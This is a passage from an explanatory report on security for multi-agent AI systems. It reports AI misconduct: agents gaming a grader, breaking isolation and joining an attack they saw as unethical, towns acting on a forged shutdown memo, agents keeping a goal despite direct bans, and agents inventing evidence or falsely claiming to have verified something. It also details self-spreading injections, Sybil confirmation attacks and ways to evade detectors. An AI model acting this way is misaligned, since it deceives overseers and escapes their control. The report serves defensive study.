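If each obedient agent contacts five others and 30% of recipients obey, g is 1.5 and the tenth round of forwarding adds about 58 obedient agents on average. If only 15% obey, g is 0.75 and the spread dies out after an average of four agents have obeyed, including the first.

Microsoft Research's message could not grow in this way because it told each agent to choose only one other, so k was one and g could not exceed one. A single copy went round the group, and it lasted because the agents nearly always obeyed. If each had obeyed 90% of the time, all six would have obeyed in only about 53% of tests. A forum post is much more dangerous. If 100 agents read a post and each one that obeys reposts it, the message can grow when slightly more than 1% of readers obey.

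Chance strongly affects whether a message keeps spreading when only a few agents are involved. In the example with five contacts and 30% compliance, a message that has already deceived one agent still dies out about 32% of the time. One failed attack is therefore poor evidence that a platform is safe. Growth slows once the message starts reaching agents that have seen it before. If agents choose their contacts at random and obey only once, a message with g = 1.5 that doesn't die out early reaches about 58% of a large group. The agents in the Microsoft test obeyed more than once, so the message did harm even when it returned to an agent.

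Microsoft Research writes that testing agents in isolation can't reproduce any of its attacks. This seems too strong for the self-spreading message. A developer can estimate p by sending the message to one agent a hundred times and counting how often the agent complies and forwards it. That test can't measure k, which depends on the directory, the messaging tools and the other agents. But a developer who knows the platform can estimate k too, and the two numbers together give a reasonable indication of whether the message would spread.

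### Files, libraries and posts

Agents can also pass on an attack without sending anything, when one person's assistant writes a file and another's reads it. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies this kind of spread in simulated organisations. Most have at most 12 agents, but three larger ones each have 30 people and their assistants, about 190 tasks and 60 time steps. Three infected files start with three agents that are far apart in the file-sharing network.

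In these larger runs of thirty agents, at least one file passed from writer to reader in between 77 and 148 of the 870 possible pairs, so most agents never read most others' files. Each agent had between 2.6 and 4.9 readers on average, so an attack would need to infect roughly 39% of readers in the sparsest network, or 20% in the densest, to keep spreading. The true thresholds are probably lower, since an agent that reads several infected files can be infected by any of them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* treats the larger runs as descriptive, because each model went through each organisation only once.

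A shared library can spread a bad idea among agents even without an attacker. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematics problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to trick the automatic grader. The trick spread through the agents' shared knowledge library, and within 27 minutes the group had gotten the remaining 34 marked as solved.

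A small minority of the agents was enough to ruin nearly half of the group's results. Clark puts those that readily used such shortcuts at 9% and those that hesitated first at 5%. A growth factor calculated for the whole group would not show this. Competition also drove the spread, according to DeepMind. An attacker who posted a similar shortcut could benefit from the same pressure.

### Hop limits and rate limits

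Microsoft Research recommends limits on how far and how fast messages can travel. A hop limit stops a message after agents have forwarded it a set number of times. A rate limit caps how many messages an agent can send in a given period. The next table applies these limits to the earlier example and counts the agents that obey, including the first.

| Change | Contacts (k) | Compliance (p) | g | Average number of agents that obey |
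|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | Grows until new recipients run short |
| More cautious agents | 5 | 15% | 0.75 | 4 |
| Each agent may contact only three others | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| The message may travel three hops | 5 | 30% | 1.5 | About 8 |

Both limits work even if the agents remain just as gullible. They also restrict honest work, since agents need to pass on messages about genuine emergencies too.

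A rate limit reduces k only if the message stops mattering before the agent can send more. Otherwise it only delays the spread, which is useful if someone is watching. The limit must also cover the channel the attacker uses. The platform's 30-minute wait applied to posts, but the self-spreading message travelled by direct message and went all the way round the group in under 30 minutes.

A more serious weakness is that hop limits count only how often agents forward a message, so an agent that reads it and writes a new one may restart the count at zero. To prevent this, the platform would have to treat everything an agent writes as a continuation of what it just read, which would soon block ordinary conversation. A compromise is to carry the count over only when a message requests something sensitive, such as private data or a payment.

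An attacker can also start with many agents at once. At g = 0.9, one starting agent leads to an average of ten affected agents, so 20 lead to about 200 if the group is large enough. Limits on forwarding therefore need to be combined with limits on how many accounts one party can open.

### Work that nobody had authority to assign

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research investigated how the agents behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board in about five days.

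At first the agents mostly asked one another for help. Later they shared ideas and divided up the work. One agent became a coordinator without anyone appointing it, and during its active periods it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Other agents accepted these assignments and passed parts of them on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. Some agents put considerable pressure on others when recruiting them for experiments that could make the recruits fail their own tasks.

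After the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined, though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. According to Wijk and colleagues, they joined because they expected the attack to help the group's research into cheating the test, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

No outside attacker wrote these messages, and the agents shared a strong interest, since many faced impossible tasks and wanted a way to pass anyway. They might have been less willing to follow a stranger with a different aim. Still, the coordinator's assignments had only the authority that the wording of a message on a board gave them, and hundreds of agents were working under such arrangements within days. An attacker who could post on such a board wouldn't need to invent a trusted role, because the agents were already creating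 such roles.

### A smear campaign

Groups of agents use reputation to decide whom to believe, so attackers have reason to damage other agents' reputations or take advantage of a good one. In the second of Microsoft Research's attacks, the attacker persuaded one agent to post a false claim that another was behaving suspiciously. The attacker then got a few more agents to vote for the post and comment on it, but never posted publicly.

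The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents. Some agents made up supporting evidence, including a claim that the target had been probing for access permissions. When one agent called the thread "a vibes-based witch hunt", its comment received more downvotes than upvotes. The principal of the agent that posted the claim had neither written nor approved it, and nothing on the forum connected the thread to the attacker.

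These totals are less impressive than they look. The agent that started the thread wrote 108 of the comments, so the other 41 agents wrote fewer than five each on average. The study also doesn't report how many comments an ordinary post gets from agents that wake up every few minutes and read a forum. The invented evidence is more worrying than the volume, because a later reader could mistake several fabrications for independent confirmation.

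On this platform, an agent with a poor reputation also loses some of its tools. Anyone who can steer the votes therefore has some control over other agents' permissions. Microsoft Research doesn't report whether the target lost access to anything. A safer design might let low scores reduce how widely a post appears, but require a person or a fixed rule to withdraw tools.

### Borrowing an agent's good name

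Another attack used an agent's good standing to obtain private data. The target agent had its principal's medical schedule, preferred pharmacy, emergency contact and disability accommodation. The attacker told a different agent that that agent's job was to help the target settle in and report what it learned. The attacker never contacted the target.

The second agent turned this short instruction into a questionnaire with a friendly introduction and sent it to the target. The target disclosed all four kinds of data over five messages, and the second agent reported them to the attacker. As with other attacks through intermediaries, the target saw only the last sender, which in this case apparently believed that it was helping.

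An identity check would not have stopped the leak because both agents were genuine, and a hop limit would not have stopped it because the questionnaire was new text. Forbidding the target to send medical information to any other agent would have stopped it, however trustworthy the request appeared. Elsewhere on the platform, agents forwarded fake security alerts to their own principals, so the attacker could reach people as well as software.

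### Three auditors with one owner

An agent that receives a suspicious request can ask others to confirm it. Microsoft Research exploited this precaution using Sybil identities, which are several identities that one party controls and presents as independent. The attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names through the normal sign-up. Each contacted the victim in different words about the same invented audit and named the other two as colleagues who could confirm it.

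Many agents complied, though the study doesn't report how many agents it targeted. One victim heard from all three accounts within eight seconds, then replied with the names of five agents it had corresponded with, a summary of each conversation, and the times and numbers of messages. Another added text from the attacker to its standing instructions, which could have influenced everything it did afterwards. A third claimed to have already completed the verification, but the logs contained no sign of this.

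Some agents refused. One wrote that "a chorus is not a credential", which is correct if the agents that agree may all have the same owner. To check the audit properly, the victim would have had to find a contact independently of the attacker, such as from a list of auditors kept by the platform's operator.

### What agreement is worth

How much agreement between agents proves depends on whether they could have been wrong separately. Suppose five reviewers vote on whether a request is safe, and each is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are wrong is

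10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

If five reviewers are each wrong 20% of the time and all make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also wrong 20% of the time, and four of them add nothing. This can easily happen when the reviewers run the same model, have the same instructions or read the same misleading summary.

Real reviewers' errors will usually be partly shared and partly independent. If their errors coincide completely in half of the cases and are independent in the other half, the majority is wrong about 13% of the time. Increasing the number of reviewers from five to 21 lowers this only to about 10%, because adding reviewers doesn't correct the mistakes they share.

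An attacker who controls some of the votes doesn't need reviewers to share mistakes. The next table assumes that the honest reviewers err independently and that every error favours the attacker.

| Sybils among the five reviewers | Honest reviewers who must err | Chance of a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 5.8% |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 18% |
| 2 | 1 of 3 | 49% |
| 3 | None | 100% |

With two Sybils, the attacker wins about half the votes despite controlling a minority, and can raise those odds by concentrating on one honest reviewer.

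The same reasoning applies when an agent asks for confirmation instead of holding a vote. The odds that a claim is true change with each report by the factor

P(report if the claim is true) ÷ P(report if the claim is false)

A confirmation from a reviewer who is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds that an audit is real by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. Suppose those odds start at one to ten, or about 9%. Three independent confirmations multiply them by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which raises the probability to about 86%. Two copies of one reviewer's opinion multiply the odds only by 4, which raises the probability to about 29%. Three Sybils would confirm the audit whether it was real or not, so their confirmations multiply the odds by 1 and the probability stays at about 9%.

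Agents rarely hold a formal vote or know the size of the group. They may judge the group's view by the last few agents they met. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (2026), twelve agents meet in random pairs, and each remembers its last five encounters. After 15 rounds among honest agents, the experimenters replace some of them with adversaries that always make the same choice. If three of the twelve were adversaries, they would make up most of an honest agent's memory about 13% of the time. An agent that adopts the choice it remembers most often can then influence the next agent it meets, even though most of the group disagreed at the start.

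### The Byzantine bound

Distributed computing has a well-known answer to how many members a group needs to tolerate some bad ones. A Byzantine fault is one in which a participant may do anything, including telling different participants different things. Lamport, Shostak and Pease named the problem after generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors. If up to f participants may be faulty, the group needs

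n ≥ 3f + 1

participants in total. Four participants can tolerate one faulty member, seven can tolerate two, and ten can tolerate three.

The reason is easiest to see when messages may arrive late. The faulty participants may never answer, so the group must be able to decide after n − f replies. But perhaps the missing participants are honest and merely slow, in which case all f faulty ones are among those that replied. The honest replies then number n − 2f, and they must outnumber the faulty ones:

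n − 2f > f

This gives n > 3f. If the network guarantees delivery times and participants sign their messages, smaller groups can reach agreement, because a liar can't alter what others said without leaving evidence.

The bound assumes that the group knows its members and that no more than f of them are faulty. Free registration undermines this assumption. A platform with 100 honest agents stops meeting the bound once an attacker registers 50 more, since 150 is less than 3 × 50 + 1. A program can easily register that many. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had 2.6 million registered agents within its first weeks, too many for anyone to have checked who owned them all.

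Agents that share a model undermine the assumption in another way. The number f includes every participant that departs from the agreed procedure, whatever the cause. If ten agents run the same model and read the same hostile page, the number of faulty participants may rise from zero to ten, even though each agent has a different honest owner. Using several models helps only if they differ in which attacks they resist.

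Even when the assumptions hold, the procedure guarantees only that the honest participants agree with one another. It protects the group against members who lie about the information they received, but it doesn't check whether that information was true. The honest participants could all agree on a false hotel price because each looked it up on the same altered page.

### Several publishers, one source

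The calculations suggest that an attacker should gain from making one source look like several. Boots (2026), in *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, tested this with a small language model. The simulated network had twelve honest agents, three each for coordinating, research, verification and publishing. They prepared briefs about events or supplies, and a separate record held the facts and permissions. All the agents ran Qwen3-4B, the model used in his earlier experiment on reminding an agent of its promises.

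In one test, a coordinating agent saw three reports that all rested on the same unsupported claim. It marked the claim as verified in 45 of 60 cases (75.0%) when the reports came from one publisher and in 47 of 60 (78.3%) when they came from several. The difference is too small to show that the number of publishers mattered.

This doesn't mean that the model resists false consensus. For event briefs, it accepted the unsupported claim every time from a single publisher, so adding publishers could not raise the rate. The difference comes entirely from supply briefs, where acceptances rose from 15 to 17 out of 30. The model also accepted every supported claim. For event briefs, its "verified" label was therefore as likely on a false claim as on a true one, so the label should not change a reader's odds that a claim is true, even though the agent is honest, and is no better as evidence than a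 Sybil's.

Boots also compared networks with and without public reports. In both, 40.0% of the agents other than the one that first received the false material made an unsupported verification or requested something they weren't allowed to do. But agents in both networks could also send each other reports privately, so the false material could still spread without public reports. In the networks with public reports, agents published 90 of them, and 21 contained wrong values marked as verified. These could have misled others after the experiment ended.

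### Correcting what a group believes

Retracting a false claim at its source may not correct the reports that others have built on it. Boots sent all twelve agents a correction in each of 30 networks. One version named only the original source, and the other also named the later reports that depended on it. Naming the later reports reduced the share of decisions that remained wrong from 14.4% to 8.1% and raised the number of faulty reports that their authors repaired from 16 to 36 out of 63.

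Every agent received a notice in both versions, so the improvement came from what the notice contained. The more effective notice may have helped by telling agents which reports to distrust, or by attracting more attention because it was longer. In either case, the sender needs a record of which sources each report used, and that record misses any source an agent used without citing.

Clearing agents' conversation history didn't help. After a correction, agents that kept their history made 62 of 120 decisions correctly, and agents with an empty history made 57. The earlier conversation apparently contained useful information as well as false claims, though the difference may be due to chance.

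Correcting the facts did not stop agents from requesting unapproved actions. All 90 coordinating agents still did so after every kind of correction, including one that reminded agents of what they were allowed to do. A gateway outside the model blocked every request. The small model also made many errors without an attacker, and only 38 of 70 networks in ordinary trials completed their tasks safely, so larger models may recover better.

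### Eight towns and a false memo

A much longer experiment with much stronger models found similar problems. The American company Emergence AI created eight virtual towns with ten agents each. According to Inc. Russia, seven each ran on a single model, among them Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the eighth mixed several. The agents earned money, voted, built tools and kept memories, and they could amend their constitution if 70% of those still alive agreed. Most towns ran for 16 days.

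Between the fourth and seventh days, the researchers sent the agents links to a malicious page, at first from an unknown sender and then supposedly from another resident. In a third wave, they put the malicious instructions in the message itself. The Grok town had already failed on the fourth day because its agents ran out of energy. In each of the seven other towns, agents recognised the danger and warned the others.

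The warnings didn't end the attack. Some agents continued to use the malicious material, and some saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One tried to open the link again about 46 hours after the attack ended. Techno-Science, a news site, points out that someone checking straight after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

On the tenth day, all the agents saw a memo, forged in the name of the town's administrator, about a coming law that would shut down advanced AI systems, including their own world. Agents in every town began acting on the memo before verifying it. 78 minutes later, the Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage, and over the next five days it approved several constitutional amendments, one of which abolished the central bank. Agents in the DeepSeek town checked the claim and published a denial after two hours and 45 minutes,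 but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to deny it publicly.

Requiring seven votes out of ten gave little protection here, because the researchers deceived all ten voters with the same document. In most towns the voters also ran the same model. A rule delaying laws until a day after major news would have given the DeepSeek agents, but not the Claude agents, time to publish their denial.

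Techno-Science reports that none of the eight towns withstood all three kinds of attack, the third of which exposed agents' private memories to others. The eight include the Grok town, which never faced the first attack. Each model had only one town, and each town was run only once, so the differences between towns may be due as much to chance as to the models. For example, a vote that happens to pass early can change everything that follows.

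A group of agents can hold on to a goal that its operators want it to drop, even if no attacker planted it. Agents in the Claude town decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, divided the work and received replies from four real people. They kept the goal through four rounds of restrictions, including a direct ban in their standing instructions. Removing a planted goal from one agent's memory may achieve little if its neighbours still have the goal and can explain it to that agent again.

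### Norms that spread

Protective habits can spread by the same routes. On the Microsoft platform, one agent began posting frequent warnings about suspicious content, although it had been instructed only in general terms to protect its principal's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became one of the most popular posts. Other agents later repeated the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before.

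Microsoft Research concludes that a few agents' norms made the network more resistant. In the growth formula, the manifesto would have lowered p for every agent that read it. The conclusion is plausible, but the study had no comparable network without the manifesto, and it doesn't report how much less successful any attack became. The agents had also seen earlier attacks and the discussion about them, so some might have become more careful without the manifesto.

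A platform can't rely on such norms unless it can tell a sincere warning from a hostile one. The smear campaign also began with an agent warning others about suspicious behaviour, and the agents that joined in may have thought they were protecting the group.

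## Defences that limit trust between agents

An agent may be unable to tell a sincere warning from a hostile one. Developers can limit what any message can cause, so that even a convincing lie does little harm, or they can estimate whether each message is trustworthy and discard those that aren't. Attenuated tokens, human approval and hop limits take the first approach, but they still let an agent plan its next step around an attacker's text. Some newer designs also restrict how such text can influence the agent's planning.

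The card-check attack on the travel system is a useful test of these designs. In this attack, a false error on a hotel's page leads the planner to order a €60 payment to the attacker.

### Separating the planner from the reader

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed the dual LLM pattern, which splits an agent between two language models. One plans the actions but never reads text from outside. The other reads the outside text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues developed this idea into CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design that also tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules about its use. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. If a single agent booked the Lisbon trip, the steps would be:

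1. The planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that fetches hotel pages, extracts the prices, picks the cheapest room within budget and pays for it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from a web page, the interpreter gives the page to the reading model, which returns a value in a fixed form, such as a price.
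4. The interpreter stores that value with a record of its source and of who may see it. The planning model never reads it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a rule written in code to the values in the call, then allows or blocks it.

The card-check attack fails because the planning model finished the program before the system opened the hotel's page. The program contains a payment for a room but none for a card check. The false error may deceive the reading model, but that model can only return a price or report that it found none.

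The attacker could instead leave the price alone and change the account number for the room payment. Separating the two models doesn't stop this attack, because the program was going to pay the hotel anyway and the attacker doesn't need to add a step. CaMeL's rules can stop it, because the interpreter has recorded that the account number came from a web page. A rule that account numbers must come from the company's own supplier list would block the payment.

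Tracking sources also gives CaMeL an advantage over a sandbox, which limits the systems a program can reach. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email, an injected prompt can still make an agent send private data out in a plausible message. CaMeL can block that message based on where its contents came from.

Outside text still has some influence on an agent's actions under CaMeL. If the program tries a second hotel when the first is full, anyone who can edit the first hotel's page can send the booking to the second by marking the first as full. CaMeL's interpreter can also fail to record such influence. Suppose a program pays supplier A unless a web page contains a request to pay supplier B. If the page contains no such request, the interpreter may label the choice of A as trusted, even though the page's author determined it.

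### When one protected agent instructs another

Running CaMeL on each of the four agents in the real travel system would not be enough. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates why with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each protected by CaMeL and running GPT-5.2. The user asked the agents to send a summary of job applicants' details to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to send the same details to an outside email address.

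The orchestrator and the database agent followed their original programs, but the orchestrator's program copied the summary, including the attacker's line, into its written instruction to the notification agent. That agent treats whatever the orchestrator writes as its user's request, so its planning model read the line and added an email to its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In the travel system, the planner could do the same by copying the relay's report into its order to the booker.

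The multi-CaMeL defence splits each delegation into a message and a set of variables. For example, the planner might send the booker the message "pay the hotel the agreed price", with the hotel's account number and the price as variables. The booker's planning model receives the message and the variables' names, but not their values. The interpreter enforces the split by rejecting any message that depends on a tool's output. It also passes on each variable's record of origin, so the booker can apply the same rules to the account number as the planner would.

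Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result about systems in which agents form a tree and each parent delegates to its children. Any such system with at least two agents and one untrusted tool is open to this attack, even if every agent is secure alone. A parent that reads untrusted text can copy it into a child's instruction, and a child that reads it can return it to the parent, which can copy it into the child's next instruction. The proof assumes that some user request will lead an agent to pass on a tool's output in this way. This assumption is mild because orchestrators are meant to pass on results.

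Multi-CaMeL's guarantee also applies only to agents arranged in a tree. Agents that post on a forum or share a memory have no parent whose instructions they can safely follow, and nobody has yet extended the proof to them.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the protection on an adapted version of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks with planted attacks. They divided each set of tools among two to four specialised agents and added an orchestrator. The next table gives attack success rates from 949 attacked tasks per model and set-up.

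| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both released in 2025. The two 2026 models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, resisted the attacks almost completely without CaMeL, so the test doesn't measure how much CaMeL would help them against a better attacker. Multi-CaMeL's advantage over protecting each agent separately is based on about nine successful attacks out of 4,745. The job-applicant demonstration and the proof are stronger reasons to use it.

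CaMeL also makes agents less capable. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, protecting each agent separately lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the loss was 13.4 points. Multi-CaMeL lowered completion by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for those two models.

Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it gets an unexpected result, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths in its program. Sometimes an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for other dates, and the program continued without detecting the mismatch. A travel-booking agent could book the wrong week in the same way.

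These figures don't include the effect of CaMeL's rules, because Peters-Gill and colleagues ran it without any. Without rules, CaMeL fixes which calls an agent makes but not the values in them, so the changed account number would get through. Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with its rules on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. By their count, CaMeL completed 49 tasks, got 22 wrong and blocked 26. The strict version of CaMeL that stopped every forged-data attack on GPT-5.2 also failed to complete most of its ordinary tasks. A company that wants protection against false values can therefore expect to lose more legitimate work than the AssetOpsBench results suggest, at least until it has adjusted the rules to its own tasks.

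### Fixed graphs of permitted calls

A developer can also restrict which agents may call which others, and in what order, without changing how the agents plan. A permitted-call graph shows the allowed calls as arrows between agents, and ordinary software rejects any call that doesn't follow an arrow.

Jha and colleagues proposed ControlValve in 2025 to stop control-flow hijacking. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes its two stages. Before the agents read anything untrusted, a language model draws a graph for the task, in which each arrow is a permitted call, and writes a rule in plain language for each arrow. While the agents work, software checks every call against the graph, and a second language model judges whether the call obeys its rule.

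In the travel system, the graph could require the planner to choose an offer before calling the booker. The card-check attack would fail because the planner tries to order a payment straight after a failed price search. If the attacker instead showed a normal price and described the €60 as a deposit, the planner would choose the offer first and the call would follow a permitted path. Only the arrow's rule could stop that call, and the model checking the rule might accept a hotel deposit as reasonable.

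The quality of the graph matters just as much, because a model that draws it too loosely leaves a gap for the whole task. A developer could draw the graph by hand for a routine process such as booking travel, but open-ended research might need so many arrows that the graph would hardly restrict anything.

*COVENANT* (2026) enforces a fixed workflow more tightly. Its controller tracks the current step and shows the agent only that step's task and information. If the agent's result fails a check, the controller returns it for repair instead of moving on. *COVENANT* is meant to make agents follow a company's procedure, not to resist attackers, but hiding later steps would also make it harder for injected text to trigger them early.

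Nikolaou and colleagues check the order of calls before an agent does anything. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, translates the planning model's program into a diagram of all the paths it could take, then tests the paths against rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. For the booker, one such rule would be

A[¬pay U approved]

which means that on every path, no payment happens until approval has been given. CaMeL's own rules examine one call at a time, so they can't easily express a requirement that something must happen later, such as closing every incident ticket an agent opens. If a program breaks a rule, CaMeLoT shows the planning model the offending path and asks for a new program.

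In a test with seven unsafe programs for a security team's agent, CaMeLoT caught all seven and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers designed the test around rules that CaMeL can't naturally express, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT can enforce more kinds of rule but doesn't show how often agents break them. CaMeLoT may also reject safe programs, because its analysis relies on cautious approximations of loops and of data it hasn't seen.

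### Scoring each message

A detector can work without a fixed plan, so it suits agents that discuss a problem freely. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents A-Trust, which scores each message between agents by measuring how a language model processes it.

The measurement uses attention, the weights that determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. Parts of the model called attention heads calculate these weights. A-Trust gives the message to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weights model, together with the task, the earlier messages and a description of an honest agent. For each head in each layer, it takes the weights α₁ to αₙ that the last token gives to the message's n tokens and combines them into a geometric mean:

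attention to the message = (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)^(1/n)

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A-Trust averages over the layers, which reduces a message of any length to 32 numbers. Six simple statistical models then use those numbers to estimate the probability of six kinds of fault:

- false facts
- faulty logic
- irrelevance
- bias
- unclear wording
- poor writing

If any probability exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message.

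To train these models, the researchers assembled more than 20,000 messages, most of them with exactly one fault. Attention was higher for faulty messages than for sound ones, and different heads responded to different faults. In tests on agents, A-Trust caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages, while a language model asked to rate the messages caught 50% to 68%. A-Trust took 0.41 seconds per message, compared with 11.7 seconds for the language model.

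He and colleagues then compromised one, two or three agents in a group of four that answered physics questions. One attack altered messages to make the group refuse to answer. Another spread misinformation, and its success rate is the share of questions the group got wrong.

| Compromised agents | Refusal attack without A-Trust | Refusal attack with A-Trust | Wrong answers without A-Trust | Wrong answers with A-Trust |
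|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 94.6% | 23.5% | 63.9% | 46.8% |
| 2 of 4 | 96.3% | 26.1% | 67.3% | 48.6% |
| 3 of 4 | 97.2% | 28.4% | 69.8% | 49.1% |

In the paper's text, the refusal attack is below 25% with three compromised agents, but the table lists 28.4% for physics and 27.5% for mathematics. The misinformation figures overstate the attack's effect, because the group got 39.6% of the questions wrong with no attack. With one compromised agent, misinformation added about 24 points to the error rate without A-Trust and 7 points with it. With no attack, A-Trust still flagged nearly 10% of messages and raised the error rate by 3 points.

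All the agents in this experiment ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024. A-Trust also cut the success rate of the refusal attack on physics questions from 89.7% to 15.9% for agents running GPT-4o. No published test appears to cover agents running models from 2026.

The card-check attack would be difficult for A-Trust to catch. The relay's report is relevant, clear and well written, so only the score for false facts could expose it. That score is the weakest of A-Trust's six and wrongly flags a third of sound messages at its chosen threshold. He et al. therefore send uncertain cases to another language model that can search the web, but a search for the hotel's terms could return the page the attacker edited.

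### Finding the compromised agent

G-Safeguard (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for compromised agents instead of bad messages. After each round of discussion, it builds a graph with the agents as points and their messages as links. It converts the text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. A graph neural network, a model that learns from connections as well as content, then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents that wrote to it and estimates the probability that the agent is compromised. If G-Safeguard flags an agent, it cuts the agent's outgoing links for the next round, so the agent can still read messages but can't send any.

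Since G-Safeguard acts only after a round has ended, it mainly prevents an attack from spreading. In one test, agents running GPT-4o mini answered common-sense questions in a chain. The attack success rate was 29% at the start. After three rounds, it was 46% without the defence and 27.5% with it. In attacks through tools, the defence reduced the final rate from 36.5% to 3.0% for GPT-4o mini. For Llama 3.1 70B, it reduced the rate only from 69.6% to 60.8%, partly because half of the attacks had already succeeded at the start.

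The other models in these tests, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are also from 2024. *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity* (2026) rebuilt G-Safeguard for a recommendation system in which agents represent users and products. The rebuilt version reduced the spread of misinformation among the user agents in every case, which suggests the method works beyond the discussions it was designed for. G-Safeguard still needs training examples with labelled attackers, and a company may not have any for its own system.

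Some later detectors don't need labelled attacks, but their tests can assume other knowledge, such as the number of attackers. The detector in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) flags the three most suspicious agents as attackers. In a group with no attacker, it would cut off three honest agents, so a real system would also need a way to decide how many agents to flag.

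Cutting links is also a poor fit for the travel system. The relay is the only source of hotel prices, so isolating it stops all bookings. An attacker could exploit this by putting obviously suspicious text on a hotel's page, hoping the relay repeats it and the defence isolates the relay.

### Attackers who know the detector

In *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026) argue that detectors like G-Safeguard did well in tests partly because the test attackers were easy to recognise. The attackers wrote long, insistent messages, while honest agents wrote short ones about the task. An attacker who knows this can write more like an honest agent.

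Suppose a detector gives each message's embedding h a score s(h) and accepts the message if the score is zero or higher. Let γ be the lowest score of any honest message, and suppose that moving a distance d between embeddings changes the score by at most L × d. A malicious message at distance d from an honest one then scores at least

γ − L × d

so the detector must accept it whenever d ≤ γ/L. If γ is 2 and L is 4, every message within 0.5 of an honest one gets through, whatever it says. Training on obvious attackers can make this worse, because a detector that separates the two groups easily may learn a large γ.

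The paper tests three ways to exploit this. In *slow drift*, the attacker starts with the right answer and moves towards the wrong one over several rounds. In a *benign wrapper*, a long, sensible message ends with a short malicious instruction. In *chaos seeding*, the attacker encourages honest agents to disagree, so that no message stands out. According to Zhang and colleagues, all three systematically bypass detectors that rely on embeddings.

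They also propose measuring the sending model's confidence. A model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and widely spread probabilities suggest uncertainty. The system can withhold uncertain messages or attach a confidence score for the recipient to consider. Using confidence this way improved robustness in their tests, but the uncertainty signal weakened as honest agents began to repeat the false claim, especially in densely connected groups. The method also requires access to the sender's token probabilities, which another company's agent may not provide. In the card-check attack, the relay could be quite confident in its summary because it would be accurately reporting what the page says.

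He and colleagues discuss adaptive attacks on A-Trust but don't test any. They consider it unrealistic for an attacker to refine messages against the trust scores, because the scoring system is inside the company's software. But they published their code, and A-Trust uses an open-weights model, so an attacker could build a similar system and refine messages on it.

The system also keeps a record of each agent and removes any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over the last 20 questions. In the experiments, this removed every attacker and no honest agents. An attacker that lied in only half of its messages would probably escape. If A-Trust flags 85% of lies and 10% of honest messages, it would flag about 48% of that agent's messages. Lowering the limit to 40% would catch more such attackers, but it would also risk removing honest agents whose work looks unusual.

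Knowing how CaMeL works gives an attacker less of an advantage. Even an attacker who has read all of its code can't get text to the planning model unless the interpreter has a bug or one agent passes the text to another as an instruction. But the attacker can still look for actions that the rules should restrict but don't. The tests of multi-CaMeL didn't include attackers who adapted to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's perfect score as immunity, because a large public competition produced successful attacks on every frontier model it included.

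### Training models to distrust their peers

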